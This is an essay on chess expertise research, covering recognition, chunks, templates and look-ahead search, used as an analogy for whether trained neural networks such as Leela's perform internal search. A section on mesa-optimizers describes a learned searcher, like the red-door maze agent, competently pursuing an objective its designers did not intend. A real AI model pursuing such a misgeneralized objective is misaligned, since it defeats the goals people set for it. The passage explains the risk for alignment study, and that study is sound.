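# Expert intuition and deliberate search in humans as a model for trained neural networks

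## Recognition, search and the question about trained networks

Psychologists most often explain how skilled people make good decisions in terms of two processes, expert intuition and deliberate search. An experienced chess player or firefighter often knows what to do at a glance, because the situation resembles many earlier ones. The same person can also stop, think of several actions, imagine where each would lead, and pick the best one. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about how much each process contributes. Much of their research has been on chess players, because chess is a clear task with an unusually good measure of skill.

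Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, ask a similar question about neural networks. A trained network might work mainly by quick learned rules, or it might itself search for actions that serve some objective. Researchers can't tell which from its behaviour alone, and its inner workings are hard to interpret, so they often reason from humans, who seem to do both.

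### One chess decision

Forty-eight Swiss chess players individually studied the same middlegame position in 1986. Each had up to 30 minutes to find White's best move, thinking aloud and without touching the pieces. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) prints the whole record for one player, a strong amateur aged 24.

For the first two minutes this player hardly calculated. He noticed that White had an isolated pawn and a well-placed knight, judged that one of Black's bishops was badly placed, and mentioned a knight move as the first that came to mind. This is *recognition*, which means matching a situation to stored patterns that bring a move, a plan or an evaluation to mind.

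Then he began to *search*, which means generating several candidate actions or lines of play, evaluating them, and choosing by the result. Over the next eleven minutes he considered eight *base moves*, which are moves White could play immediately from the position on the board. He followed some of them a long way. One line started with a quiet queen move, went through a string of captures, and ended nine plies deep. A *ply* is one move by one side. He did not like the final position because it gave Black chances on the queen's side. Each position he considered during the search is a *node*, and he considered 52 nodes in 13 minutes.

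He didn't examine every candidate move this way. He spent about six seconds on moving a bishop to h6, remarked that it didn't look good, and went on without considering any replies. He was using a *heuristic*, a quick learned rule that maps features of a situation to an action or an estimate of value without comparing alternatives. Recognition and heuristics overlap a good deal. They differ mostly in that recognition involves a store of familiar patterns, while a heuristic can be any quick rule, even a crude one like "don't move the king early".

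He finally pushed a pawn, a move that scored 1 on Gobet's scale from 0 for a losing move to 5 for a winning one. The winning move was a bishop capture on d5. He had imagined that capture in three of his lines, but always a few plies in, and he never considered playing it first. Search can only select from the candidate moves that come to mind, and in human players those come largely from recognition.

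He could not have solved this by examining every possible line. A typical middlegame position has about 35 legal moves. If each of those allows about 35 replies, and so on, looking four plies ahead means 35 × 35 × 35 × 35, or roughly 1.5 million lines. At his pace of four positions a minute, that would take more than eight months of nonstop work. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that even grandmasters seldom look at more than a hundred continuations before they move.

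Here, "stronger" means having a higher *Elo rating*, a measure of playing strength computed from results against rated opponents. The difference between two players' ratings determines the score expected of each. Under the current regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.76 per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth half. After a game, a player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, times a factor that is 20 for most established players rated below 2400.

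The Swiss amateur had a rating of 2001. Against a master rated 2200, he should score about 0.24 per game. He would gain about 15 points (20 × 0.76) if he won and lose about 5 if he lost. Gobet counts players rated 2000 to 2200 as experts and those rated 2200 to 2400 as masters, and says grandmasters are generally above 2500.

### What happens inside a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a learning algorithm runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs fall short of a target, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have done better. It repeats this a huge number of times. People choose the target, the training data and the general shape of the network, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished network turns a chess position into a move, so there is a question about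 what those rules are.

One run of a network from input to output is a *forward pass*. The input goes through a fixed number of layers, each of which transforms the numbers that the previous layer produced. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It takes a position as input and outputs a probability for every legal move. Leela normally combines this network with a search procedure that programmers wrote by hand, but Jenner and colleagues left the search out. With one forward pass per position, the network alone still had a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, though Lichess ratings are not the same as FIDE's.

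Jenner and colleagues set out two possible explanations for how the network plays so well. It might look ahead, working out future moves somewhere between its input and its output. Or it might have learned many heuristics about the current position. For example, a knight fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once, is often a good move and has a recognizable geometry, so a network could learn to favour any move that makes that shape. It would then play many strong forks without representing anything about what happens next.

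The human player could spend 13 minutes on a hard position and a few seconds on an easy one, while a network with 15 layers does the same amount of calculation for both. Any search it does in a forward pass has to fit into those 15 steps, although each step works on all 64 squares in parallel.

Search, as the term is used here, requires evaluating more than one candidate and choosing between them, so a system that follows only a single line into the future is looking ahead but not searching.

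Research on this network has produced mixed results. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in certain positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the look-ahead varies a lot between positions. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that a learned preference for safe play sometimes overrides it.

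### Mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the vocabulary for the alignment version of the question. It calls a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Learning algorithms fit this definition, since they search through possible parameter settings for ones that do well on the training target. The trained network might fit it too, in which case the paper calls the network a *mesa-optimizer* (using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta") and the learning algorithm that produced it the *base optimizer*.

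This definition depends on how a system works, not on what it achieves. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but does not search for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, two chess networks could choose identical moves in every training position, one by heuristics and the other by searching for moves that lead to positions it scores highly. Only the second would be a mesa-optimizer. The search procedure that programmers put around Leela's network does not count, because training did not produce it.

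The difference between recognition and search matters even when both produce the same moves, because the moves may differ once the situation changes. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that heuristics have to be good in advance for every case the system will meet, whereas a system that searches can work out the best action for the case in front of it. A searching system could therefore remain competent in circumstances that training never covered, which is useful if it has the right objective.

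A trained network that searches may not have the right objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, and in training all the doors happen to be red. The agent could learn the objective of reaching doors or the objective of reaching red things, and training would reward both equally. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent with the second objective would still navigate skilfully, but to a red object instead of the door its designers intended. An agent that had memorized a list of turns would more likely get lost, which is a less worrying failure.

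The answer also affects how researchers might check a system. If a network contains an objective and a search that uses it, researchers have a specific structure to look for and read. The network's goal may not be stored in any single place if its behaviour comes from thousands of separate heuristics.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this distinction. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out in reply to *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that search only generalizes well if the system correctly identifies its options, their consequences and how good those consequences are. A learned search could get any of these wrong in a new environment.

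Hubinger and colleagues contrasted tic-tac-toe, which a few simple rules solve perfectly, with chess. They guessed that, given realistic limits on computation, a plain trained network would plausibly have to learn something like an internal tree search to play chess well. They also thought that most networks of the time were probably bundles of well-tuned heuristics, because developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it. They could do little more than guess, because there was no precise general definition of an optimizer and the tools for looking inside networks were weak.

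### Three claims about humans

People who use the human case in this argument rely on at least one of three claims:

1. A selection process outside a system can produce a system that searches.
2. Most of an expert's strength lies in recognition.
3. Practice turns search into recognition.

These often run together in discussion, but they need different evidence, and it is perfectly possible to accept one and doubt another.

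Evolution is the evidence that outside selection can produce search. Hubinger and colleagues treat natural selection as a base optimizer that produced the human brain, a mesa-optimizer. On their account, plants only carry out heuristics that evolution has already tuned, whereas humans can work out what to do in situations that none of their ancestors faced, which is how they can build computers. Humans also don't care much about evolution's objective, the spread of their genes, and some decide not to have children.

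If evolution could produce a searching system with its own objectives, perhaps gradient descent, the usual learning algorithm for networks, could too. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof", and they do not expect it to stand up to intense scrutiny. The analogy rests on a single history that nobody can rerun under other conditions. It also depends on what human brains do, which is disputed. Matthew Barnett objected in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that humans clearly fail the 2019 definition, because most of their optimization is implicit.

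The evidence for the claim about where expert strength lies comes from experiments and records of play. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied a top grandmaster who played about half a dozen grandmasters at the same time. Such play leaves little time to look ahead, yet his results corresponded to a rating only slightly below his usual one. This kind of evidence concerns people who are already experts, in a domain with exact ratings, and does not show how evolution made their brains.

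Applied to networks, the claim suggests that a system could become very capable using learned heuristics and only a little search. How much search that involves depends partly on the definition. The essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) treats search as a matter of degree, with a process being more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before it returns the best one. In the discussion below the essay, its author estimates that human problem solvers directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities, while standard search algorithms evaluate millions on realistic problems, and calls this kind of human reasoning "not very search-like". The Swiss amateur's 52 positions fit that estimate.

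According to Gobet, players build up thousands of large memory patterns for typical positions through years of practice, and these patterns come to include a judgement of who stands better. A player who can judge a position on sight has less reason to calculate further. But Gobet thinks practice also makes search easier, because familiar patterns bring to mind moves and even whole sequences of moves. A player might therefore search more on the way to mastery and less after reaching it. Gobet infers this by comparing players of different strength, not by following the same players as they improved.

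Engineers can deliberately set up this kind of learning in machines. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, includes a network that proposes moves and learns partly by imitating the results of a much slower search. The 2022 essay expresses doubt that this network searches when it runs alone, but suggests that it might still fail in unfamiliar situations much as a search would, because it learned to copy one.

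## 1946 to 1996: chess masters, chunks and templates

The position that was too hard for the Swiss amateur came from a game that Adriaan de Groot played in Amsterdam in 1936. De Groot was a psychology student and a strong tournament player. Between 1938 and 1943 he showed this position and others to some of the best players in the world and wrote down what they said. He published his results in Dutch in 1946, and the English version is *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978).

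### De Groot's grandmasters

Six grandmasters took part, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. De Groot also tested Dutch masters, two women's champions of the Netherlands, five players he called experts and five weaker club players. Some sessions took place on the ships that carried players to and from a 1939 tournament in Buenos Aires.

Each player sat opposite de Groot and thought aloud about an unfamiliar position until choosing a move, as the Swiss players did later. De Groot had no tape recorder and took the words down by hand, so the players had to name the squares instead of muttering "he takes, I take". Most of them said this slowed their thinking. Euwe hardly minded, but another grandmaster, Salo Flohr, kept falling silent.

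From these records de Groot counted how long each player took, how many first moves he considered, how many moves he mentioned altogether, and how many plies his longest line ran. He had expected the stronger players to calculate deeper. Five of the grandmasters and all five experts studied the position that Gobet later reused. These are their averages, with the quality of the chosen move on Gobet's scale from 0 to 5:

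| | Five grandmasters | Five experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Moves mentioned altogether | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Longest line, in plies | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Quality of the chosen move | 4.8 | 2.6 |

The two groups have similar results in every row but the last. Four of the five grandmasters chose the winning move, and none of the experts did. Alekhine and Paul Keres found it without looking more than five plies ahead. One expert spent 22 minutes on the position and looked ten plies ahead, but did not find it.

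The winning capture on d5 gives up a bishop for a knight. If Black recaptures with a knight or a bishop, White wins material within a few moves. If Black recaptures with the pawn, one black knight can't safely move and a black bishop has no open diagonal. The grandmasters saw that much and played the move without working out the rest. An ordinary club player could have calculated as much, but de Groot thought weaker players didn't seriously consider trading the white bishop for a knight because the bishop looked like a strong attacking piece. Many of their records don't include the capture at all.

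Ten people and one position are little evidence, and individuals varied a lot. The grandmasters also weren't trying very hard. De Groot noticed that they didn't concentrate for more than five or ten minutes, while some of the weaker players felt they were sitting an exam. If the grandmasters would have searched more in a real tournament, the table understates their search. Gobet also calculated figures for two of de Groot's masters, who were stronger than the experts and weaker than the grandmasters. They averaged 93 positions and 13 plies, far more than either group. Although they are only two people, their results are a reason to be careful about saying that search stays constant as skill rises.

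De Groot compared extremely strong players with merely strong ones. Three of the five experts in the second group had been champions of the Amsterdam chess association, and the book prints only two records from ordinary club players that Gobet could use. Later writers have often wrongly reported that de Groot found no difference between experts and novices. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet objected to this in 2008, and when they compared experts with novices on de Groot's own problem, the two groups searched in clearly different ways. Descriptions of the study had already become less precise by 1973, when the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon summed it up as a comparison of masters with "weaker players". A later replication, *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011), supports de Groot's overall conclusions for the comparison he did make, but psychologists continued to argue about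 how much search matters at other levels.

### Five seconds at the board

De Groot thought grandmasters chose better moves because experience let them see at once where to look, not because they searched more. In 1944 he tested this by showing players a position for a few seconds, taking it away, and asking them to reconstruct it. The four players, each at a different level, were Euwe, de Groot himself (a master), a former champion of Utrecht, and a weaker club player. Euwe placed about 93% of the pieces correctly and the club player about half, according to Gobet's *Expert Memory* (1998).

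Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with better controls. They tested one master, one Class A player (rated 1800 to 2000) and one beginner. They hid a chess position behind a partition, removed the partition for five seconds and put it back. The player then set up whatever he remembered on an empty board. If he made a mistake, they cleared his board and showed him the position again.

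The middlegame positions had about 25 pieces. After one look the master placed about 16 correctly, the Class A player 8 and the beginner 4. Then Chase and Simon scattered the pieces from real positions at random over the board. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master's better memory was limited to positions that resembled real chess.

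The master complained that some of the real positions looked unreasonable, and that he couldn't make sense of a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces. Chase and Simon then tried nine calmer positions, and the scores rose to 81%, 49% and 33%. The master recognised four of the nine as coming from games he knew, each within a second. He scored 83% on those and 79% on the others, so he wasn't relying on memory of particular games.

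### Where one chunk ends and the next begins

Chase and Simon's explanation was the *chunk*, a familiar group of elements that a person stores and recalls as one unit. Most people can repeat back about seven unrelated letters, but they can repeat back many more when the letters form short, familiar words. Likewise, a master who sees a castled king and its pawns as one chunk can hold more of the board in a short-term memory of ordinary size.

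To study the chunks, Chase and Simon had to find where each one ended. They filmed the players and measured the time between piece placements to a tenth of a second. A player should place the pieces from one chunk in quick succession, then pause while recalling the next chunk.

Chase and Simon used a second task to decide how long a pause marked the boundary between chunks. The player copied a position that stayed in view, looking at it as often as he liked, and the experimenters could see each glance. He seldom paused more than 2 seconds between pieces placed after the same glance, but the gap averaged about 3 seconds when he looked back between two pieces. Chase and Simon therefore used 2 seconds as the boundary in the memory task.

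A cut-off like that could be arbitrary, so they checked whether it reflected how the pieces were related on the board. For each pair of pieces placed consecutively, they noted whether one attacked or defended the other, whether the two stood on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a colour or a type. Pairs within a burst had far more of these relations than chance would produce. For example, neighbouring pawns that defend each other made up 23% of the pairs from a single glance but less than 2% of all possible pairs. Pairs separated by a long pause looked much more like random pairs. The mix of relations in the memory bursts had a correlation of 0.89 with the mix in single glances, where 1 would be a perfect match, and about zero with the mix expected by chance.

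The chunks were small. In middlegame positions the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 and 2.4 for the other two players. More than three quarters of his chunks were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour. He also recalled more chunks per position, 7.7 against 5.7 and 5.3, which went against the theory. If everyone's short-term memory holds the same number of chunks, he should have recalled bigger chunks but no more of them. Chase and Simon suggested that he might organise his chunks into something larger, or that he might be working out where some pieces ought to be.

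Three players is a small sample, but the basic result has held up. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, tested 25 rated players and 25 people who could not correctly describe how a knight or a pawn moves. Instead of timing pauses, they counted pieces as a chunk if a person recalled them together on two separate trials. The size of the largest chunk still increased with chess rating. The two methods sometimes produce different chunk boundaries. One participant's recall contained a single chunk of six pieces by the repetition method and three chunks by the pause method.

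### Tens of thousands of patterns

The best-known figure from this research, the 50,000 chunks a master is supposed to have in memory, is an estimate extrapolated from a computer program. Simon and his colleague Gilmartin wrote the program in 1973. It stored patterns of pieces and used them to reconstruct positions, which it did better than Class A players but worse than masters. They estimated that matching a grandmaster's recall would take between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. Simon and Chase pointed out that a competent English speaker knows a similar number of words, and that learning so many patterns would take at least ten years.

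A later simulation suggests how rough this estimate is. In *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) had a program learn up to 70,000 patterns from grandmaster games and tested its recall along the way. Recall rose with the logarithm of the number of patterns, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. A small error in measuring recall therefore leads to a large error in the estimated number of chunks.

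The estimate also depends on what counts as the same chunk. The psychologist Dennis Holding, who had a rival theory, argued that one chunk could serve for both white and black pieces and for the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, which would cut the number of chunks by half or more. Gobet and Simon tested this by flipping boards from left to right, which leaves every attack and defence intact but puts the pieces on different squares. If chunks stored only the relations between pieces, flipping the board should not affect recall. The program's chunks did include locations, and its recall fell from 65% to 53%. Human players also recalled the flipped boards less well. Gobet and Simon concluded that each chunk is a specific pattern in a specific place, though they allowed that players might also store some general patterns.

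### How a chunk suggests a move

Chase and Simon linked players' memory of positions to their choice of moves by treating each chunk as the "if" part of an if-then rule. In Gobet's description, the player's memory sorts what he sees through a series of tests, each taking about a hundredth of a second, until it reaches a stored pattern. Moves he has learned to associate with that pattern then come to mind as candidates.

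For example, a player who has often seen a white queen and bishop lined up against a pawn beside the castled king will think of capturing that pawn before he checks whether a black knight defends it. To check, he imagines the position after the capture. That position also contains familiar patterns, which suggest the next moves to consider. Recognition therefore helps a master at every position he imagines during a search, as well as at the one on the board.

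There is some direct evidence that moves come to mind this way. In one of de Groot's 1944 trials, he and Euwe each looked at a position for five seconds, and both thought of a move although their task was only to remember the pieces. De Groot thought of the move played in the actual game, while Euwe thought of the only winning move.

Most of the evidence is less direct. Gobet reports that in a group of 25 players, rating accounted for 72% of the variation in how well they recalled briefly shown positions. Rating accounted for only 29% of the variation in the quality of the moves his Swiss players chose, though they were tested on a single position, which is a noisy measure of skill. Recall clearly goes with skill, but that doesn't prove that the stored patterns produce the good moves, since years of practice would improve both recall and move choice.

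Chase and Simon made a stronger claim in their introduction, that masters reach by fast perception what they once worked out by slow, conscious reasoning. Their comparison of three people at different levels could not establish that practice turns search into recognition.

### Two objections and the template

Timing was the more serious problem for the theory. On Chase and Simon's account, storing a new chunk in long-term memory takes about 8 seconds. A player who sees a board for 5 seconds has no time for that, so everything he recalls must be in short-term memory, and the next thing he attends to should push it out.

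Gobet describes a 1976 experiment in which Neil Charness made chess players wait 30 seconds before reconstructing a position and gave some of them other work in the meantime. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8%. Even looking for the best move in a different position did little harm to recall. Strong players can also look at several boards in a row for a few seconds each and then reconstruct four or five of them fairly well. At seven chunks a board, they would be holding about 30 chunks in short-term memory, which has room for seven.

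Gobet and Simon found chunks of up to 15 pieces in masters when they applied the 2-second rule to new data, so the chunks may be much bigger. But an exact arrangement of 15 pieces rarely recurs, so a master would need to store a huge number of them to have much chance of recognising one.

Gobet and Simon's solution in 1996 was the *template*, a large chunk with a fixed core and slots that the player can fill quickly. A dozen moves into a common opening, most of the pawns and several of the pieces stand on the same squares in nearly every game, and these make up the core. The slots hold the details that vary, such as whether a rook has moved to the centre or which of two squares a bishop is on. Creating a new pattern still takes 8 seconds, but adding a detail to an existing one takes about 1 second, so a player can store a typical position during a brief look and then needs to keep track of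 only one template per board.

Players develop templates only for the kinds of position they have studied or played a lot. In the computer version of the theory, a slot forms when many stored patterns share a core but differ in the same respect, such as which piece stands on a certain square. Slots can also hold plans and likely moves. A template for an opening may lead to one for the type of endgame that often follows, which would let a player think ahead in larger steps than single moves.

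The program reproduced the results with several boards well, but it accounted less well for Charness's experiment. Gobet suggested that a template stays active for a while after the player has used it, but the program did not yet include this. He compared four theories of chess memory and judged that template theory fitted the evidence best. As one of its two authors, he could be expected to favour it, but his complaint that the other theories were often too vague to make a definite prediction was fair.

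The other objection concerned random boards, where Chase and Simon had found no advantage for the master. They had given each player only two random middlegame positions to remember, and when other researchers tested more people, the stronger players usually did slightly better. That seems hard to explain if masters do well because they recognise familiar patterns.

But random boards contain some familiar patterns by accident. Two pawns may land side by side on their usual squares, for example, and a player who knows more patterns will recognize more of them. In Gobet and Simon's simulation, recall of random boards rose slowly as the program learned, reaching 23%, or about six pieces out of 25. Template theory keeps this explanation, which answers the objection with ordinary chunks and doesn't need slots.

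### What a chunk leaves out

A chunk in these programs is essentially a list of pieces and the squares they stand on. Strong players also seem to notice what the pieces can do. In one of the 1944 trials, the experimenter mistakenly set up a black pawn where a bishop should have been. De Groot, who was taking the test himself, looked at the board for seven seconds and then couldn't work out where Black's missing bishop was. He was surer of what the pieces could do than of which pieces were there. He reasoned that the bishop couldn't be on b4 or a5, because he would have noticed that it could capture a knight arriving on c3, and that it probably wasn't on f8, because he thought Black could castle.

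Chase and Simon found something similar when they picked out the 18 strongest attacks in their positions. In 11 of them, the master had recalled at least two of the attacking pieces as part of one chunk. Colour was often the only relation Chase and Simon recorded between these pieces, which belonged together because they were aimed at the same king.

Researchers still disagree about whether strong chess players group positions by abstract similarity without being told to. According to Gong and colleagues, Linhares and Brum found that stronger players were better at grouping positions this way, and Bilalić and Gobet replied that the players did so because the instructions told them to. Both pairs of researchers could be partly right if players use different kinds of representation for different tasks.

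Chunks also don't include a test of whether the suggested move works in the current position. Templates partly address this, because they include a judgement of which side stands better. But the theory came from memory experiments, and as late as 1998 Gobet acknowledged that nobody had written a program that could both reproduce those experiments and play chess, let alone play it like a master.

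## 1981 to 2012: how much of chess skill is search

Dennis Holding, who thought Simon had overestimated the number of chunks a master needs, also doubted that chunks were the main reason masters play well. In a 1985 book and a 1992 article, he argued that psychologists gave too much weight to recognition and too little to search. According to his own theory, SEEK (search, evaluation and knowledge), strong players look further ahead than weak ones, judge the resulting positions better, and rely more on general knowledge of chess than on thousands of specific patterns.

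Holding pointed out, reasonably, that de Groot had tested too few players to rule out a real difference in search between grandmasters and experts.

In 1982 Holding and Reynolds showed random positions for a few seconds to players from novice to expert level. The stronger players didn't remember the positions any better, but they searched more effectively when they had to find the best move. Random positions contain few familiar patterns, so the stronger players' advantage seemed to come from something other than recognizing them.

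Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, replied that the memory test covered only the position on the board, but recognition also helps with the positions a player imagines while looking ahead. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If most of the useful recognition happens during the search, a five-second memory test is a poor measure of it.

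Holding also wrote, incorrectly, that the chunking theory left out search. Chase and Simon had used chunks to explain how a master searches. Both theories could also explain why strong players judge positions better, including positions they have only imagined. They differed instead on how much search matters and where the moves in it come from.

Gobet and Simon had the better evidence on where the moves come from. The psychologist Pertti Saariluoma gave players positions with two forced checkmates, a familiar one and a shorter but unusual one. Masters usually chose the familiar one. A player who relied only on calculation would have no reason to prefer the longer mate, so familiar patterns were apparently directing the search. Gobet and Simon also complained that Holding never explained how a master chooses the few lines to follow. SEEK needed a mechanism for that choice, and recognition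 was an obvious candidate.

### How far players look ahead

In 1981, Neil Charness measured search in players rated from 1284 to 2004, who had up to ten minutes for each position. The average depth of their lines increased by about half a ply for every 200 rating points. On that trend, the strongest player would look less than two plies further ahead than the weakest. None of them was a master, so the result doesn't conflict with de Groot's. Charness suggested that depth might stop increasing at some level above theirs.

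Saariluoma's 1990 results suggested that search might even decrease at the highest skill levels. His players had ten minutes to find a move in tactical positions, which turn on immediate threats and captures. Gobet reports that masters rated around 2200 searched the most, averaging 52 nodes and a depth of 5.1 moves. A grandmaster and an international master (the title below grandmaster) averaged 23 nodes and 3.6 moves. The evidence for this decline seems to come from only two people, but de Groot's few masters had also searched more than his grandmasters.

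Gobet's study of the 48 Swiss players had larger groups, with 12 players at each of four levels. Class B, the lowest, means a rating between 1600 and 1800. All of them worked on the same position from de Groot's experiment, and these are their averages:

| | Masters | Experts | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the chosen move (0 to 5) | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Nodes considered | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
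| Average depth, in plies | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Longest line, in plies | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Base moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Minutes before starting to search | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

If search were the main source of skill, stronger players should consider more nodes and look deeper. They looked deeper on average, by about 0.6 plies per 200 rating points, close to what Charness found. But their longest lines were not reliably longer, and they did not reliably consider more nodes. The Class B players seem to have considered fewer, but individuals varied so much, from 4 nodes to 177, that the difference could be due to chance.

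If recognition were the main source of chess skill, stronger players should orient themselves sooner, consider fewer base moves, and stay with a promising move instead of jumping between several. The masters did all three. They considered half as many base moves as the Class A players, and when they returned to a move they had already analysed, they mostly did so without trying a different move in between.

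These differences were mainly between the masters and the two lowest groups. Masters and experts did not differ reliably on any of the measures, even though their ratings were about 200 points apart and the masters' moves look better in the table. A study with twelve people per group and this much variation can detect only fairly large effects.

Gobet also checked whether search could explain the link between rating and the quality of the chosen move. After he controlled for the number of nodes and the two measures of depth, the share of variation in move quality associated with rating fell only from 29% to 17.6%. So something besides the measured search helped the stronger players. Gobet thinks this probably includes recognition, but he did not measure recognition directly, and better judgement of the final positions would have the same effect.

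The deepest line in the study, 23 plies, came from a Class A player. Gobet suspects that this player couldn't evaluate the positions he was imagining, so he continued until he reached an endgame simple enough to judge. A master could have stopped much earlier. Depth is therefore an ambiguous measure of skill, since a player may look far ahead either because he is good at it or because he can't evaluate the earlier positions.

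### Harder positions

De Groot's position can also fail to reveal differences in how far ahead players can search. A player who judges positions well needs to look no more than nine plies ahead to see that White is winning, so a grandmaster who could look 30 plies ahead would have no reason to do so.

Campitelli (2003), in *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise*, therefore chose some positions that needed much more calculation. He tested only four players, but each had 30 minutes per position and thought aloud. One position was another of de Groot's, which had no single solution. The other two were an endgame that required comparing many possibilities and a middlegame that required calculating very long lines. Campitelli told the players that each of these two had one solution, which they had to find.

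| | Grandmaster (2550) | International master (2500) | Expert (2100) | Class B (1750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot's position: nodes | 310 | 374 | 144 | 90 |
| De Groot's position: average depth | 4.8 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Endgame: nodes | 313 | 385 | 186 | 86 |
| Endgame: average depth | 8.5 | 7.9 | 10.2 | 2.7 |
| Middlegame: nodes | 487 | 456 | 128 | no data |
| Middlegame: average depth | 19.0 | 16.3 | 7.2 | no data |

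The two strongest players considered far more nodes than anyone of comparable strength in the earlier studies. In the middlegame position, the grandmaster's longest line was 39 plies. Across the three positions, average depth increased by 2.4 plies per 200 rating points, four times as much as in Gobet's experiment. That figure is very rough because there were only four players, and it depends heavily on the middlegame position. In de Groot's position, the grandmaster looked hardly any deeper than the expert.

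More search did not always produce a better move. In de Groot's position, Campitelli gave the Class B player's choice 4 points out of 5 and the grandmaster's choice 3, although the grandmaster had considered more than three times as many nodes. In the endgame, the three stronger players found the best move, but the Class B player did not.

De Groot had shown the same position to Max Euwe, a stronger player than Campitelli's grandmaster. Euwe considered 25 nodes and decided in seven minutes, while Campitelli's grandmaster considered twelve times as many and used the full half hour. De Groot had to remind two of his five players to imagine themselves in a real game, so Campitelli suspects that some of them found this hard. This is another reason to doubt that de Groot's figures show how much grandmasters can search.

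In *Adaptive expert decision making*, Campitelli and Gobet (2004) concluded that earlier research had "vastly underestimated" how much experts can search. They reported that skill strongly affected the depth and speed of search and the number of nodes, with values for strong masters sometimes ten times higher than in previous studies. They argued that experts adapt, relying mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and searching extensively when a position is hard and they have time. On this view, Saariluoma's two strongest players may have searched so little because they recognised the answers and saw no need to continue.

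Connors, Burns and Campitelli then repeated de Groot's experiment with 22 players and two positions, in *Expertise in complex decision making*. The 11 grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the 11 experts and Class A players, and both groups searched substantially faster than players in previous studies. Even so, the overall results fitted the predictions of recognition theories. The difference in speed between stronger and weaker players isn't by itself evidence against recognition, because a player who gets his next move from a familiar pattern doesn't have to spend time working out the options.

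All of these counts come from what players say while they think. A player may imagine several moves in the time it takes to name one, and may skip moves that seem too obvious to mention. The counts are therefore better for comparing players than for measuring how much anyone searches. Later researchers have tried to get around this problem by fitting computer models to players' moves. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) discusses this method.

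### How chunks could make search deeper

Gobet had already combined the two explanations in a computer model called SEARCH, described in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997). The model applies template theory to looking ahead. In that theory, large familiar patterns have slots for details.

The model has a store of patterns and an image of the board, which corresponds to a player's "mind's eye". When it recognises a pattern that has a move attached, it makes that move in the image and then looks for patterns again. When it finds no pattern with a move attached, it uses a general heuristic to choose one. Each step takes time, and the image becomes less clear as the line of moves gets longer.

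A larger store of patterns helps with both problems. The model finds moves faster, so it can follow a line further in the same time. Templates also make its image of the position easier to maintain, because the model can record a change by filling a slot instead of rebuilding the whole position.

Patterns also shorten search, because they come with evaluations. On balance, stronger players in Gobet's simulations looked deeper, but with diminishing returns. Average depth was a power function of the number of chunks, so each doubling of chunks multiplied depth by the same factor, which was less than two. If the power were one fifth, for example, a player would need 32 times as many chunks to look twice as far ahead.

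Gobet later gave figures for a version of the model with 150,000 chunks, which is roughly grandmaster level. In its search, 62% of the moves came from templates, 23% from smaller chunks, and 15% from heuristics. These figures describe the model and not real grandmasters, but they illustrate the theory's claim that recognition supplies most of the moves even when a grandmaster is calculating.

This weakens the opposition between the two explanations. Holding took deeper search by strong players as evidence against the chunking theory. In Gobet's model, however, having more chunks leads to deeper search. Masters may look two plies further than amateurs because recognition makes calculation easier, so this difference cannot show that recognition matters less.

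There is some evidence that the ability to search does depend on familiar patterns. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, describe an experiment by Bilalić and colleagues with players who specialised in particular openings. These players remembered positions and solved problems much better when the positions came from their own openings. The difference was about 200 rating points, so a grandmaster playing outside his speciality would perform only at the level of a master. A general talent for calculation should have been equally useful in both kinds of position. But the players may also have remembered good plans from their own games, which would have saved them from calculating at all.

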